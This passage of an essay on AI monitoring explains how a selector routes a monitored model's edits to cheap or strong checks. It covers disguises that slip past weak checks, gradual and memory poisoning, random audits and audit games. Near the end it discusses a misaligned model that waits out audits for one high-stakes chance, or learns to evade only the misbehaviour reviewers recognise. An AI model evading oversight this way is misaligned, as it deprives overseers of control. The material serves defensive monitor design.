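The remaining attacks either cause harm that the categories leave out or spread harm over several edits that each look minor. Categories can also be too broad. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that setting a quality floor for each category leaves the averaging problem within each category, where good results can still hide bad ones.

### Selecting on features that the harm depends on

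Research on malicious PDF files suggests that a selector should rely on features that an attacker can't change without breaking the attack, rather than on those that best separated harmful from harmless inputs in the past. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) looked for such features by deleting or replacing each object in a malicious file, running the result in an isolated environment, and keeping the features whose removal or replacement stopped the malicious behaviour. For one detector, only eight of about 6,000 features qualified. A standard statistical method, used to pick the eight most useful features, found only three of these. Many features that predict malice well, such as whether a file names its author, do so only because attackers haven't bothered to change them.

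EvadeML, a program that automatically alters malicious files, had evaded the original detector with 84% of them. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it was poor at ordinary detection. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of the malicious ones.

Classifying on conserved features alone was also less robust than the first test suggested. The researchers wrote another attack that exploited a bug in how a second detector extracted its features, and it beat that detector's conserved-features classifier every time. A third version, which used all the detector's features but was trained on simulated attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged, stopped 98% of the same attacks. Conserved features therefore seem to work better as a constraint when training on all the features than as a replacement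 for the others.

The company could find its own conserved features in the same way, by altering a harmful edit one feature at a time and running the command again. The server that the command contacts would probably be one, and the title wouldn't. Adding the server to an average distance achieves little, as the twenty-feature example showed, so the selector should require neighbours to match on it exactly. An edit with an unfamiliar server would then have no neighbours and go to the reviewer. The company would have to do an isolated run of each edit that contains a command, and review every honest change of server.

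When the selector can't observe an input's effects, it can still avoid relying on what the input's author claims. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing based on application instructions and validated metadata, so that a user can't get a request treated as easy by writing "classify this as easy" in it. An attacker can still compromise an approved server, or choose a goal that doesn't involve one.

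### Scoring checks on harmful inputs

The selector in the three-check example chose the classifier because it had passed seven harmless neighbours. A more cautious selector would score a check only on harmful past inputs near the new one. It would also use the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a short run of successes doesn't give a check a high score. The earlier calculation for attacks that never succeed also applies here. At 95% confidence, a check that caught all n harmful inputs has a catch rate of at least 0.05^(1/n).

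Catching three harmful inputs out of three shows a catch rate of only at least 37%. To show a rate of at least 90%, a check must catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. If a region holds fewer harmful inputs than that, the selector treats the check's catch rate there as unknown and runs the strong check. The disguise in the three-check example would then fail, because removing the harmful neighbours also removes the evidence needed to select the classifier.

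The drawback is that nearly every region starts out unknown. If one edit in a thousand is harmful, the company would need about 29,000 past edits in a region to find 29 harmful ones. It can reduce that number by adding harmful edits written by its own testers. On release notes, the classifier caught 44 of the 48 that went to it alone, or 92%, with a lower bound of about 82%. If the company requires 80%, release notes can go to the classifier alone. None of the other three kinds of page qualifies, and release notes wouldn't either if the company required 90%. A company that can't review that many edits can lower the requirement, and it will then know roughly what share of harmful edits it might miss.

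A check will qualify in some regions by luck. If its true catch rate is just under 90%, it still catches 29 out of 29 about 5% of the time, so with that rate in each of 50 regions, it would wrongly qualify in two or three. Attackers who can make many attempts will tend to find those regions, so a company with many regions should demand more than 95% confidence.

A designer might also limit how far away a neighbour can be, and treat any input without close neighbours as unknown. This is a sensible way to add checks for strange inputs, but it doesn't stop a good disguise, which is designed to sit close to easy cases. Elbakoury and colleagues report a test of a semantic cache, which reuses an old answer when a new question is similar enough. With a similarity threshold of 0.98, the cache reused 22 answers and all 22 were wrong, because the questions were near-duplicates but the facts behind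 them had changed. The sample is small, but an install command with one altered server name is the same kind of near-duplicate, so closeness to easy cases shouldn't be a reason to skip a check.

The attacker's best remaining option is a kind of harm that the examples don't cover. A classifier that caught 29 redirected package servers may still miss weakened security settings on the same page, so the company needs examples for each attack goal as well as each region.

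### Escalating when checks disagree

None of the changes so far uses what the checks say about the new input. If two of them disagree about it, at least one is wrong, and the strong check can settle the matter. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this idea on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files. PDFrate is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the training data and features. Its score is the percentage of trees that vote "malicious", and ordinarily anything above 50 counts as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou added a third outcome, "uncertain", for scores in the middle. With v as the share of trees voting "malicious", they defined agreement as:

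agreement = 2 × |v − 0.5|

They ran PDFrate on 100,000 documents from a real network and on 100 malicious files that imitated harmless ones with decoy elements. The attacker in this test knew the detector's features and classifier type but not its training data.

| Scores treated as uncertain | Harmless documents marked uncertain | Disguised attacks accepted as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% |
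| 40 to 60 | 0.15% | 31% |
| 35 to 65 | 0.26% | 12% |
| 25 to 75 | 0.46% | 7% |
| 10 to 90 | 1.27% | 0% |

If a stronger check examined every uncertain document, the 25-to-75 setting would cut successful disguises from 84% to 7% while escalating fewer than one harmless document in 200. Disagreement also helped detect undisguised harmful inputs. In a separate test on Android malware, Smutz and Stavrou left one family at a time out of the training data. Their forest marked an average of 83% of the missing family as uncertain or malicious, while the original detector flagged 51%.

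The method did worse against better attacks. When the attacker also had the training data, 33 of 100 disguised files scored below 25. Another attack hid a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a harmless one, and 81 of 100 such files passed as harmless even with the better of two training sets. After extraction, the hidden file got a score of 100 from the same detector. All thousand trees had missed it because they used the same description of the document, which left out the part PDFrate never unpacked.

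Varying the features that the checks use seems to matter more than varying their training data. Smutz and Stavrou built a second ensemble from 100 support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, and tested it against two versions of an attack that had easily beaten a single support vector machine. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble marked 99 of 100 attacks as uncertain or malicious for the first version and 92 of 100 for the second. When each member used all the features and a random part of the training data, the ensemble caught none. But when each member used 12.5% of the features instead of 10%, the ensemble caught only five attacks for the first version and one for the second.

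Smutz and Stavrou thought that an attack of this type would be impractical against random forests. In the same year, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presented algorithms that compute the smallest change needed to reverse a forest's decision, and reported that forests were extremely susceptible. Reversing a decision only requires moving the score past 50, so many of the resulting inputs might still fall in the uncertain range, but an attacker could aim for a lower score. Attackers can also combine several attack methods, as Li and Li point out for malware in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020).

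A monitor usually has a handful of checks instead of a thousand trees, so its measure of disagreement is cruder. Both checks have to run on every input, so they belong in the minimum set. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2%, or 200 of the company's 10,000 changes a month, compared with the 1,500 the reviewer already handles. A probe and a text classifier would be a promising pair, though Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two scores and did not use disagreement to escalate.

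A check's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a second check. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a model-based checker that accepted answers when its confidence was at least 90 out of 100. Of the answers it accepted, 81% were wrong. A simple comparison with the source text accepted only 27% of answers, but none of those was wrong. The test used small models, so the exact figures won't apply to a frontier guard model.

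### Training the selector against attacks

If the selector is a trained network, the company can train it on the kind of manipulation it will face. The robust selector of Montreuil and colleagues, whose results on pictures appeared earlier, comes from a method they call SARD. For each training input, the method searches for the small change that most alters the selector's preferences among the experts, and adds a penalty for how much they move:

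training loss = ordinary selection loss + ν × (largest shift in preferences under a small change)

A larger ν makes the selector steadier but less responsive to real differences between inputs. For pictures, a "small" change altered each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of its range.

Montreuil and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose training leaves the main model within ε₀ of its best possible average loss, and the selector within ε₁ of the best value of the training loss that the theorem uses. Then, for the usual logarithmic loss and under some technical conditions:

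excess loss under attack ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 × ε₁

With ε₀ at 0.02 and ε₁ at 0.05, the excess is at most about 0.055. This bound applies to the average, so the selector could still fail on a particular input. The excess is measured against the best possible selector under attack, which may not be very good. The bound also covers only changes within the chosen size that don't alter the experts' answers.

SARD worked well in two further experiments. In one, on predicting house prices, attacks raised an ordinary selector's error from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, while the robust selector's error never exceeded 0.18. In the other, on detecting objects in photographs, the ordinary selector's score fell from 44.4 to 9.7 in the worst case, while the robust selector's fell from 43.9 to 39.0.

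These results look weaker when compared with using no selector. On the 100-category pictures, the main model alone was right 61.0% of the time, so the 5.8 points lost to robust training were about half the benefit of selecting. Under the attack that aimed for any wrong choice, the robust selector did worse than sending every picture to the main model. In object detection, its worst score was also slightly below the main model's 39.5. The selector was clearly worth having under every attack only for house prices.

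Rewriting the text of a whole edit to resemble documentation isn't a small change in any of these senses, so the company would have to train the selector on actual imitations. A selector trained on one method of imitation may still fail against another. The study of conserved features found this problem with PDF detectors. Retraining one detector on the output of an attack called EvadeML raised the share of files on which the attack failed from 16% to 96%, but most detectors retrained this way failed completely against a different attack, MalGAN. MalGAN always failed against detectors trained on simulated attacks that left the conserved features unchanged.

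*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists a robust method for systems that train the model and the selector together. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* trains each model to estimate its own uncertainty on attacked images, then uses the models with the lowest uncertainty. But every model has to run before the selection, so a monitor that worked this way would save no computation.

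Before hardening a selector, the company should check that it does better than choosing at random, because otherwise it gives attackers something to imitate without benefiting the defender. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a learned router on 2,500 fresh maths questions. It was right on 96.28% of them, while choosing at random with the same budget was right on 96.32%.

### Choosing among the changes

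A designer can combine most of these changes, and any combination should include a minimum set of checks. Delay is often less of a constraint than it first appears. A coding agent can't wait ten minutes for a reviewer at every step, but it can work in an isolated copy of the repository and wait once, before its changes take effect. The table gives the suggested first change.

| Harm from a miss | Budget for the strong check | Delay allowed | First change to make | What still gets through |
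|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible | Enough for every action that could cause it | Minutes | Strong check chosen by potential harm | Harm outside the listed categories; inputs the strong check passes |
| Severe or irreversible | Too small for that | Minutes | Narrower permissions, so that fewer actions need the strong check | Harm that needs no special permission |
| Severe or irreversible | Any | Under a second | Minimum set of cheap checks that read different things, with effects held back until the strong check finishes | Immediate effects that every cheap check misses |
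| Moderate, with tested harmful examples | Enough for perhaps a quarter of inputs | Seconds | Cautious scores, with unknown regions sent to the strong check | Kinds of harm missing from the examples |
| Moderate, with few examples | Enough for a few per cent of inputs | Seconds | Escalation when checks disagree | Disguises that fool every check in the same way |
| Moderate, from small changes to images or other numerical data | Enough for a few per cent of inputs | Under a second | Selector trained against attacks | Larger changes, and attacks unlike those in training |
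| Minor and reversible | Very little | Under a second | Ordinary selector on top of a minimum set | Any imitation that gets past the minimum set |

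## Random audits and a reliable record of past inputs

A selector learns from its record of past inputs, but its own choices determine which of those inputs the strong check examines. When a harmful documentation edit looks easy, only the classifier runs. If the classifier misses it, nobody finds out, and the record lists the edit as harmless and correctly classified. That entry then counts as evidence that the classifier is enough for the next similar edit.

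The earlier region had 1,000 past edits, five of them harmful, and the classifier caught three of the five. Suppose the reviewer stops seeing edits from this region, and 1,000 more arrive each month, again with five harmful ones. The classifier catches three, which staff confirm, and the other two are recorded as harmless. After ten months, the classifier has caught 33 of the 35 harmful edits on record, or 94%, although it still catches only 60% of the harmful edits that arrive.

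Scoring checks only on harmful inputs doesn't prevent this. If the record starts empty, the only harmful edits in it are the ones the classifier flagged. The classifier will eventually reach 29 catches out of 29, however many harmful edits it misses.

### Labels that exist for only some cases

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, where unless the judge releases a defendant, the court can't learn whether they would have failed to return. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in evaluating a new AI system, where the data usually come from the system it would replace.

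The 2017 paper's remedy, called contraction, relies on differences between human decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, so their cases reveal outcomes that stricter judges' decisions would hide. A monitor usually lacks this variation because it has a single selector that treats similar inputs alike, but random audits create it.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the selective labels problem, and proposes filling in missing labels where experts decide consistently. This may be reasonable when the consistency reflects knowledge, but it would be a mistake in a monitor under attack, because a selector that an attacker has fooled is also consistent.

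### Poisoning a little at a time

An attacker can exploit the feedback loop deliberately. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that looks for unusual surges of traffic in a large computer network. Each week, the detector relearned what was normal from the previous week's traffic. It first removed anything it had flagged, but whatever it had missed stayed in the training data. An attacker who planned to flood a target could therefore send extra traffic along the same route beforehand, so that the detector would treat large swings there as normal.

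In an earlier paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report that the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data. After a week of poisoning that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. Attackers who increased the traffic gradually, by 5% a week over three weeks, had a 50% chance of evading detection. The group calls this gradual method a Boiling Frog attack. In *ANTIDOTE*, they tested such attacks on simulated traffic because the detector didn't work consistently on their real data from one week to the next.

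Their defence uses medians instead of means and variances, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. It resisted poisoning much better than the original detector and worked about as well on clean data. It would probably help a documentation selector much less, because an imitation enters the record among ordinary harmless edits, with the same label, and doesn't stand out as an extreme value the way the added traffic does.

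Gradual poisoning doesn't always work so well. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that it was harder against detectors based on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* concluded that limits on the attacker can make another kind of detector arbitrarily difficult to poison. A company could limit how many entries each contributor adds to the record, but that wouldn't restrain the monitored model, which writes most of the entries.

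AI agents that keep a memory between sessions have a related weakness, because attackers can poison that memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning, which succeeded about half the time on average. The agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they came from, and existing defences against planted instructions didn't solve the problem. *MemoryDojo* (2026) examines how poison from one session can enter memory and affect several later sessions.

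An attack that poisons an agent's memory can fail at three stages, according to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026). The agent has to store the attacker's information, retrieve it for a later request and act on it. If a selector's record stores every input automatically, the first stage always succeeds and the attack can fail only at the other two.

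Some defences for agents don't transfer to such a record either. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one such defence looks for disagreement between the reasoning in related memories, so it can't be applied to memories that hold only facts. Most entries in a selector's record hold only facts (an input, a verdict and a label).

### What a random audit catches

Random audits break the feedback loop by sending some easy-looking inputs to the strong check. They can also catch attackers. Let q be the audit rate and c the share of harmful inputs that the strong check catches. If the weak check always misses an imitation, an audit is the only way to catch it:

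chance of catching one attempt = q × c

chance of at least one catch in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q × c)^n

With a 20% audit rate and a strong check that misses 2% of attacks, the chance of catching any one attempt is 0.2 × 0.98, or 0.196. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.804^10, or about 0.89. The table shows other audit rates for the 8,100 changes a month that the selector sends to the classifier alone.

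| Audit rate | Extra reviews a month | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of a catch in ten attempts | Average number of successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 1.0% | 9% | 101 |
| 5% | 405 | 4.9% | 39% | 19 |
| 20% | 1,620 | 19.6% | 89% | 4 |
| 50% | 4,050 | 49.0% | 99.9% | 1 |

Random audits at a 20% rate will probably catch an attacker who needs many successes. After catching one attack, the company can find earlier ones by running the reviewer on everything else from the same contributor and on similar edits from other people. Audits are therefore useful against harm that builds up slowly or that the company can undo.

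An attacker who needs only one success still has an 80.4% chance of getting it. If that success leaks a credential or deletes the only copy of some data, catching the attacker later doesn't help. To reduce the chance of a success to 5%, the company would have to audit 97% of easy-looking edits. Irreversible actions therefore need to be checked every time.

The formula also assumes that the strong check's misses are independent. If the reviewer misses a particular imitation every time, the attacker can repeat it indefinitely without an audit catching it. People should therefore occasionally examine a small random sample of the edits the reviewer has passed.

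After a contributor or agent submits a change, the company should decide at random whether to audit it, independently of earlier decisions. Auditing every fifth edit gives the same average rate as auditing each edit with a one-in-five chance, but an attacker could learn the pattern and submit the harmful edit just after an audit. The company should also hold the change until the audit is finished. An audit that finishes after publication can correct the record, but readers may already have run the command.

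### Weighting the audited cases

The company can also use audits to estimate how many harmful inputs the weak check misses, but only if it accounts for different audit rates. Suppose it audits half of the easy-looking edits to installation and configuration pages and a tenth of all others. A harmful edit to an installation page is then five times as likely to be audited as one to a reference page.

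Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each audited case as one divided by its audit probability. An edit with a 10% chance of an audit counts as ten if the company audits it and as zero otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.1 × 10, or 1. Adding up these contributions therefore gives an unbiased estimate:

estimated misses = sum of 1/q over the misses that audits find

standard error ≈ √(sum of (1 − q)/q² over the same misses)

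Suppose the selector sends 97,200 edits to the classifier alone in a year, and 14,400 of those edits change installation and configuration pages. The audits find eight harmful edits on those pages and two elsewhere.

| Kind of page | Edits | Audit rate | Audits | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and configuration | 14,400 | 50% | 7,200 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
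| All others | 82,800 | 10% | 8,280 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 97,200 | | 15,480 | 10 | | 36 |

Without weights, the company would estimate 63 misses for the year from the ten found in 15,480 audits. The weighted estimate is 36, with a standard error of √(8 × 2 + 2 × 90), or 14. Most of that uncertainty comes from the two misses with a weight of ten. One more such miss would have raised the estimate to 46.

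If the classifier correctly flagged 24 harmful edits in the same year, a record without audits would show 24 catches out of 24. The weighted estimate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Both figures leave out harmful edits that the reviewer would also have missed.

Medical researchers face the same problem because doctors usually perform the definitive test on patients whose screening results look abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have the disease. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Weighting the biopsy results to represent all 500 patients lowers this to 57%.

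The correction can also be unstable. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%. With one case it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. An audit programme that finds no misses should therefore report an upper limit on the number of misses. At a 10% audit rate, finding none is still compatible with up to about 28 missed edits at 95% confidence.

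*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* describes a cervical cancer study in India in which researchers randomly chose some of the women who screened negative for further examination, then weighted the results to represent all 2,331 participants. They also had to adjust for missing results, because only 670 of the 781 women who came for the examination had usable biopsies. An audit that times out also leaves a missing result, and if long edits time out more often, the finished audits are no longer a random sample.

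These estimates require the record to store which check produced each label and the audit probability at the time. An unaudited edit that the classifier passed should have the label "unverified". When estimating competence, the selector should ignore such entries or at least not count them as successes. Any product or contributor exempt from audits has an audit probability of zero, so no weighting can reveal what the classifier missed there.

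Audits find harmful examples slowly. If one edit in a thousand is harmful, the company would need about 145,000 edits at a 20% audit rate to find 29 harmful ones, which would take nearly 18 months. Harmful edits written by the company's own testers can provide examples sooner, but only audits show what real attackers are doing.

### Announcing the audit rates

The company also has to divide its audits between kinds of input, and an attacker may adapt to how it divides them. Researchers study this with audit games, in which a defender commits to audit rates and an attacker who knows them chooses the most profitable target. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) points out that such a defence doesn't depend on keeping its method secret.

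Let G be the attacker's gain from an attack that succeeds, F the penalty for an attack that the defender catches, and K the cost of trying. If the weak check always misses the attack, then:

expected payoff = (1 − q × c) × G − q × c × F − K

The attack stops paying when this reaches zero. Solving for q gives the break-even audit rate:

q = (G − K) / (c × (G + F))

Suppose a harmful edit costs an attacker $50 to prepare and the penalty is $400. The edit earns them $1,000 on an installation page and $100 on a reference page. With c at 0.98, the break-even audit rate is 69% for installation pages and 10% for reference pages. If the company audits both at 20%, the reference page is no longer worth attacking, but an attack on the installation page still earns $676 on average. Raising the penalty to $4,000 lowers the break-even rate for installation pages to 19%.

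Penalties have drawbacks for the defender too. Blocki and colleagues count harsher punishment as a loss to the defender even when nobody breaks the rules, because it can create a fearful workplace. In a monitor, the reviewer can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless edits, auditing 1,620 a month would produce about 16 false accusations. The company should have a person confirm the harm before it punishes anyone.

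*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied an audit game to a hospital whose system raised more than 30,000 alerts each workday about staff opening patients' records. It simulated employees who might misuse their access, which would trigger one of seven types of alert. With a budget for investigating 90 alerts, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts of these types, a randomised policy deterred every simulated attacker. Investigating the most damaging types first did very poorly, because attackers could predict which types the hospital would neglect. Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties and assumed fully rational attackers, so the budget needed may differ in another system.

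Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in network security in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. Their simulated network produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in one set of tests the defender could investigate only 1,000. The detector gave two types of alert the highest priority, and about 48,000 of the false alerts were of these types. A defender who strictly followed the detector's priorities would never reach the lower-priority alerts that a password-guessing attack triggered.

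Dividing the investigations evenly between alert types worked significantly better than following the priorities. A randomised policy that Tong and colleagues trained against a simulated attacker did about 50% better than that, measured by the defender's losses. It also adjusted to the current mix of alerts, so it could investigate a type more thoroughly when there were few of them. In a second test, on credit card fraud, it typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Misjudging the attacker's budget made the policy only about 5% worse in the network test.

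These results limit how far a company should rely on potential harm when choosing what to review. Ranking by harm works if every input in a dangerous category gets the strong check. If the budget runs out partway down the list, attackers can switch to inputs ranked below that point. The company should reserve some audits for every kind of input, including those that seem least dangerous.

### What an AI model has to lose

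The break-even formula depends on the attacker caring about the penalty. If the company bans an outside user, that user may open another account. If the penalty F is zero and an attempt takes almost no money or effort, auditing deters the attack only when the chance of catching it is close to 100%.

It's less clear what a penalty means for the monitored model. The company can end its session, reduce its permissions, retrain it or replace it. A misaligned model with a long-term goal might treat any of these as a large loss, because it would lose later opportunities to pursue that goal. Audits could then deter small attacks but lead the model to wait for a single, more important opportunity. They would do little to deter a model whose only goal is to complete its current task, or one that has no information about the audits.

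Audits can't deter honest mistakes. Retraining a model that followed planted instructions doesn't punish whoever wrote them, though it may make the next attempt harder. The company should therefore justify its audit rate mainly by what the audits will catch, and treat any deterrence of the model as an extra benefit.

Random audits are good at catching a model that misbehaves repeatedly, because the same model may run in thousands of sessions. If it submits 100 harmful imitations across them, even a 1% audit rate has a 63% chance of catching at least one. One confirmed case is reason to examine every session that used the model. The model must not be able to influence the random draw or see its result before acting, so an agent with access to the monitor's code shouldn't be able to change how audits work.

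Retraining a model on the cases that audits catch is risky because the model might learn to avoid only the forms of the behaviour that the reviewer recognises, rather than the behaviour itself. The company should keep some audit results out of training so that it can test whether this has happened.

### Choosing checks by chance

Moving target ensembles keep a pool of classifiers and choose one or more at random for every input, rather than occasionally adding a strong check. An attacker who has prepared an input against one classifier then can't be sure that classifier will be used.

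*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that choosing a neural network at random for every query, including an attacker's test queries, made attacks prepared on other models less successful. Combining the networks gave nearly perfect protection, but only against attackers limited to small changes. *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) forms many combinations from a smaller set of classifiers. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 90% and 95% on network traffic and to about 85% on images, with little or no loss on ordinary inputs.

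Building the pool can take a lot of resources, since its members need to make different mistakes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, warns that ensembles can also make a defence slower and increase the computation it needs. The results for transferred attacks are weak evidence of how well the pool would resist an attacker who designs one input to fool all its members.

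Suppose a company has five weak checks, which miss a particular imitation 90%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. An attacker who fools the selector into choosing the first check succeeds 90% of the time. Choosing a check at random lowers this to 30%, the average of the five miss rates. But an attacker who can make five attempts, each with a fresh random choice, succeeds at least once 83% of the time.

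Running all five checks and escalating any input that one of them flags would let at most 10% of these imitations avoid escalation. If the company can easily run all five every time, that is better than choosing between them at random. Random choice is more useful for deciding when to run a check that the company can't run every time. A random audit uses it to send some inputs to the reviewer instead of to another weak check.
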